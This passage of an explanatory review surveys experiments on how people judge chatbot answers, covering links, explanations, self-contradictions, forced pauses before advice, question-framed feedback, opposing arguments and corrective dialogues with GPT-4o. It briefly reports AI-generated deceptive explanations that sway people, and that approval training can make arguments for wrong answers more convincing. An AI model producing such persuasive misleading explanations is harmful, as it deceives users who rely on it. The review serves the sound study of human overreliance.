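Whether to show an explanation beside the links depends on how accurate the system is. In the experiment, people judged answers correctly 52.6 per cent of the time with links alone and 51.5 per cent with both. If people kept accepting correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as in the experiment, showing both would be better once the system was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. For a fairly accurate chatbot, leaving out the explanation would help people catch more errors, but they would also reject more correct answers, and those extra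 rejections would outnumber the extra errors caught.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5 per cent for those without links. People who choose to click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked usually got these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

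Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the answer alone). Several participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. This could be dangerous when the links are worse. In the test of political answers that Zakon.kz described, fewer than half of the chatbots' links both worked and supported the answer.

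Asking the chatbot to check itself seems to help less. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as one asking why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Contradictions

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7 per cent of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3 per cent of the time.

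The contradictions probably helped people judge the explanations, since 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. But the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier than the other nine. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer whose explanation undermined it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. In this small set, no explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so highlighting would not have cast doubt on any right answers. But it would have missed nine of the 12 false explanations, and readers might assume that an explanation without a highlight is sound. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so the method may become less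 useful as models improve.

### Evidence on the same screen

People may ignore links because following them takes effort. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues reduced that effort by putting the evidence next to the AI system's verdict. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's stated certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

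One group saw only this information. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
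| Gap (percentage points) | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |

The explanations made no significant difference. People in every group used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones and said they relied on the evidence more often than on anything else. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to evaluate the verdicts successfully. This is likely, but everyone in the experiment had that access, so there is no comparison group. The gap is much wider than in the experiment with Theta, but the two experiments used different claims and gave participants different choices. In an early trial, people who had to say whether each claim was true tended to read the documents and ignore the AI system. The researchers then asked participants whether they would use the verdict instead,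 so the results don't show what participants came to believe about the claims.

The extra caution would also waste time in practice, because people chose to do more research on about 27 per cent of the claims the system had judged correctly.

Explanations also led people to read less of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that received explanations. This did no detectable harm, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific passages that readers could check against the documents. An explanation that quoted selectively could do more damage if it also discouraged people from reading the rest. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

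The model's stated certainty influenced people but did not help them judge its verdicts. They used 62.6 per cent of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds were wrong equally often. Participants also looked for signs of reliability in the documents, whose sources the researchers had hidden. Some put more trust in documents that contained statistics, though false documents can contain them too.

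### Thinking before seeing the advice

A reader can have all the evidence and still accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces meant to prevent this. One made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, another showed it only if they clicked a button, and the third made them decide before seeing the advice and then let them change their answer. Medical researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. Hospital examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

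The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave advice and explained it by listing the ingredients it had recognised and comparing possible replacements. For a quarter of the meals, the system failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing another. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

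| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed, on request or after deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the advice was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the three interfaces raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent. But people without AI advice got 49 per cent of the same meals right, so the interfaces recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

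Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people did about five points worse when the advice was right (bottom row). That figure is calculated from the other two rows, given that a quarter of the advice was wrong. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, this loss offset most of the gain. At these rates, the interfaces would lower accuracy if the system were right more than about 80 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it suggests that slowing people down is most useful when the system is unreliable, or when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

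The mistakes were also unusually easy to check, because the explanation listed the ingredients the system had recognised and the missing one was visible in the photograph. Someone who stops to think about an invented fact in a chatbot's answer may have nothing to compare it with. In Danry and colleagues' headline experiment, false explanations changed people's minds even though they had given their own rating before seeing any feedback.

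People found the three interfaces more complex than those that showed advice immediately (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues report that these three mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true on the strictest measure, which required people to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, those who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' improvement, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that the benefits were unequal is mixed.

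### Questions instead of reasons

An AI system can also prompt people to think by asking a question. For the vaccine headline, it might ask, "If vaccine factories use a lot of energy, does it follow that they emit more than power stations?" instead of saying that the argument lacks a comparison. The reader then has to work out the missing step.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking people questions helps them spot flawed reasoning. The 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. They recognised flawed statements better when they were asked questions than when they received no feedback, or when they received ordinary explanations from an AI system that was always right.

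Accurate explanations are a demanding comparison, but the experiment doesn't show whether questions protect people from an AI system that is wrong. A question can mislead as easily as a statement. For example, "Doesn't freeze-drying release carbon monoxide?" directs attention to an invented fact and makes it sound like common knowledge. The result also may not extend to judging whether a claim is true, because participants judged logic. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique as promising, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

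### Arguments for both sides

Showing readers a second explanation that argues for the opposite verdict lets them compare the two. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this helped people reject wrong verdicts but also led them to reject more right ones. At the rates they found, showing both explanations improves overall accuracy only if the system is right less than 60 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT was right more often than that.

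Discernment, measured as the gap between how often people sided with ChatGPT's right verdicts and its wrong ones, may still have improved. The gap was 22 points with one explanation and 29 with two opposing explanations, but the groups were small, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, people who saw both explanations judged the arguments slightly better but could no longer use the verdict of a usually accurate system as a guide.

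This loss helps explain why debate experiments have been more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. The researchers had assigned the adviser its side, so judges could learn nothing from which side it argued for, and adding an opponent removed no useful information. Debaters can also respond to each other's claims, whereas two separate explanations may never address the same point.

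A second argument is most useful when it adds a fact that the first one left out. If one explanation is that vaccine makers use a lot of energy and the other includes their industry's share of world emissions, a reader can see that the second fact settles the matter. But if two explanations differ on whether Joe Torre ranks third or fifth in all-time wins among baseball managers, a reader who can't look up the ranking has to guess or go by which explanation sounds better.

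Warren and colleagues describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each possible answer but does not recommend one. It would have the same drawback as two opposing explanations, because readers could not benefit from knowing which answer the system would have recommended.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations in which an AI system recommended an answer, predicted the answer a person would probably give, and explained how its own reasoning differed. These explanations improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. But if the person's first answer was correct and the system's was wrong, the explanation would present the correct answer as a misconception.

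### Training people to spot bad arguments

After their headline experiment, Danry and colleagues suggested teaching people to recognise logically invalid arguments. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which teaching people about informal fallacies, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument, made them better at detecting fake news. These studies don't directly test the proposal, because noticing informal fallacies is a somewhat different skill from checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

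Help at the moment of decision may be more effective than teaching. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which checklists and similar measures improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about common errors did. Warning people in advance about particular misleading techniques has also shown promise, but Rani and colleagues note that the teacher has to anticipate the technique and that the benefits often don't carry over to other kinds of misinformation.

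Training in logic does not help people spot false premises in a valid argument. To reject the version of the vaccine argument that starts from invented emissions, even a perfect logician would have to look up the real figures.

Training people to spot invalid explanations could also make them reject correct ones. In the headline experiment, honest explanations were invalid about as often as deceptive ones, so a reader who dismissed every invalid explanation would have become more sceptical without getting much better at telling the two apart. Teaching people to ask which fact would change the conclusion, and then to look for it, seems more promising because it can also help them catch false premises and missing comparisons, as well as faulty inferences.

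### Learning from conversations with AI

Corrective conversations can reduce a false belief, but people may not learn to recognise new falsehoods on their own. Rani and colleagues tested this over four weeks using news headlines with images, half of them real and half made by AI. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. GPT-4o searched the web for each headline and tried to persuade participants of the correct answer. Participants then judged new items without help.

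Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points after the conversations. Participants changed their initial answer 81 per cent of the time when it was wrong and almost always kept it when it was right. The researchers had already removed the six items that the system misjudged, so these gains show what a very accurate assistant can do. Removing those items also left participants with little opportunity to learn when not to trust the system.

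The benefit did not carry over to new items. In the final session, accuracy before any help was 6.8 points lower than in the first, though the data were compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a small improvement. On the new items that people judged after the conversations, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of this decline came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. People had therefore become worse at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious or more trusting of everything.

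These results are good evidence that the conversations did not build lasting discernment, at least over a month. They are weaker evidence that the conversations damaged it, because no group did the same tasks without AI. People may have become tired or bored, especially by the end of a 40-minute session, which would fit their better performance at the start of sessions. The analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited, because the rest dropped out or failed attention checks.

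Participants were not always good judges of what they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as starting out sceptical but coming to feel that the AI was teaching them, even though unaided accuracy across the whole sample did not improve. The classification is rough, though. The paper uses the same quotation from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

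The AI's conversational strategies may have affected how accurately people judged fake items. The researchers used a language model to classify the strategies in each conversation, then compared them with people's accuracy on these items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18, not statistically significant) but higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). Playing devil's advocate correlated with much lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.56), but this result is based on only six of the 48 cases analysed. The researchers tested many strategies and assigned none of them at random, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

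The result for guiding questions agrees with the earlier experiment on explanations framed as questions, and suggests that help that builds skill may reduce immediate accuracy. Feedback on correct answers might also help people learn, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though recognising a bad adviser is easier than recognising a false headline from an unfamiliar source.
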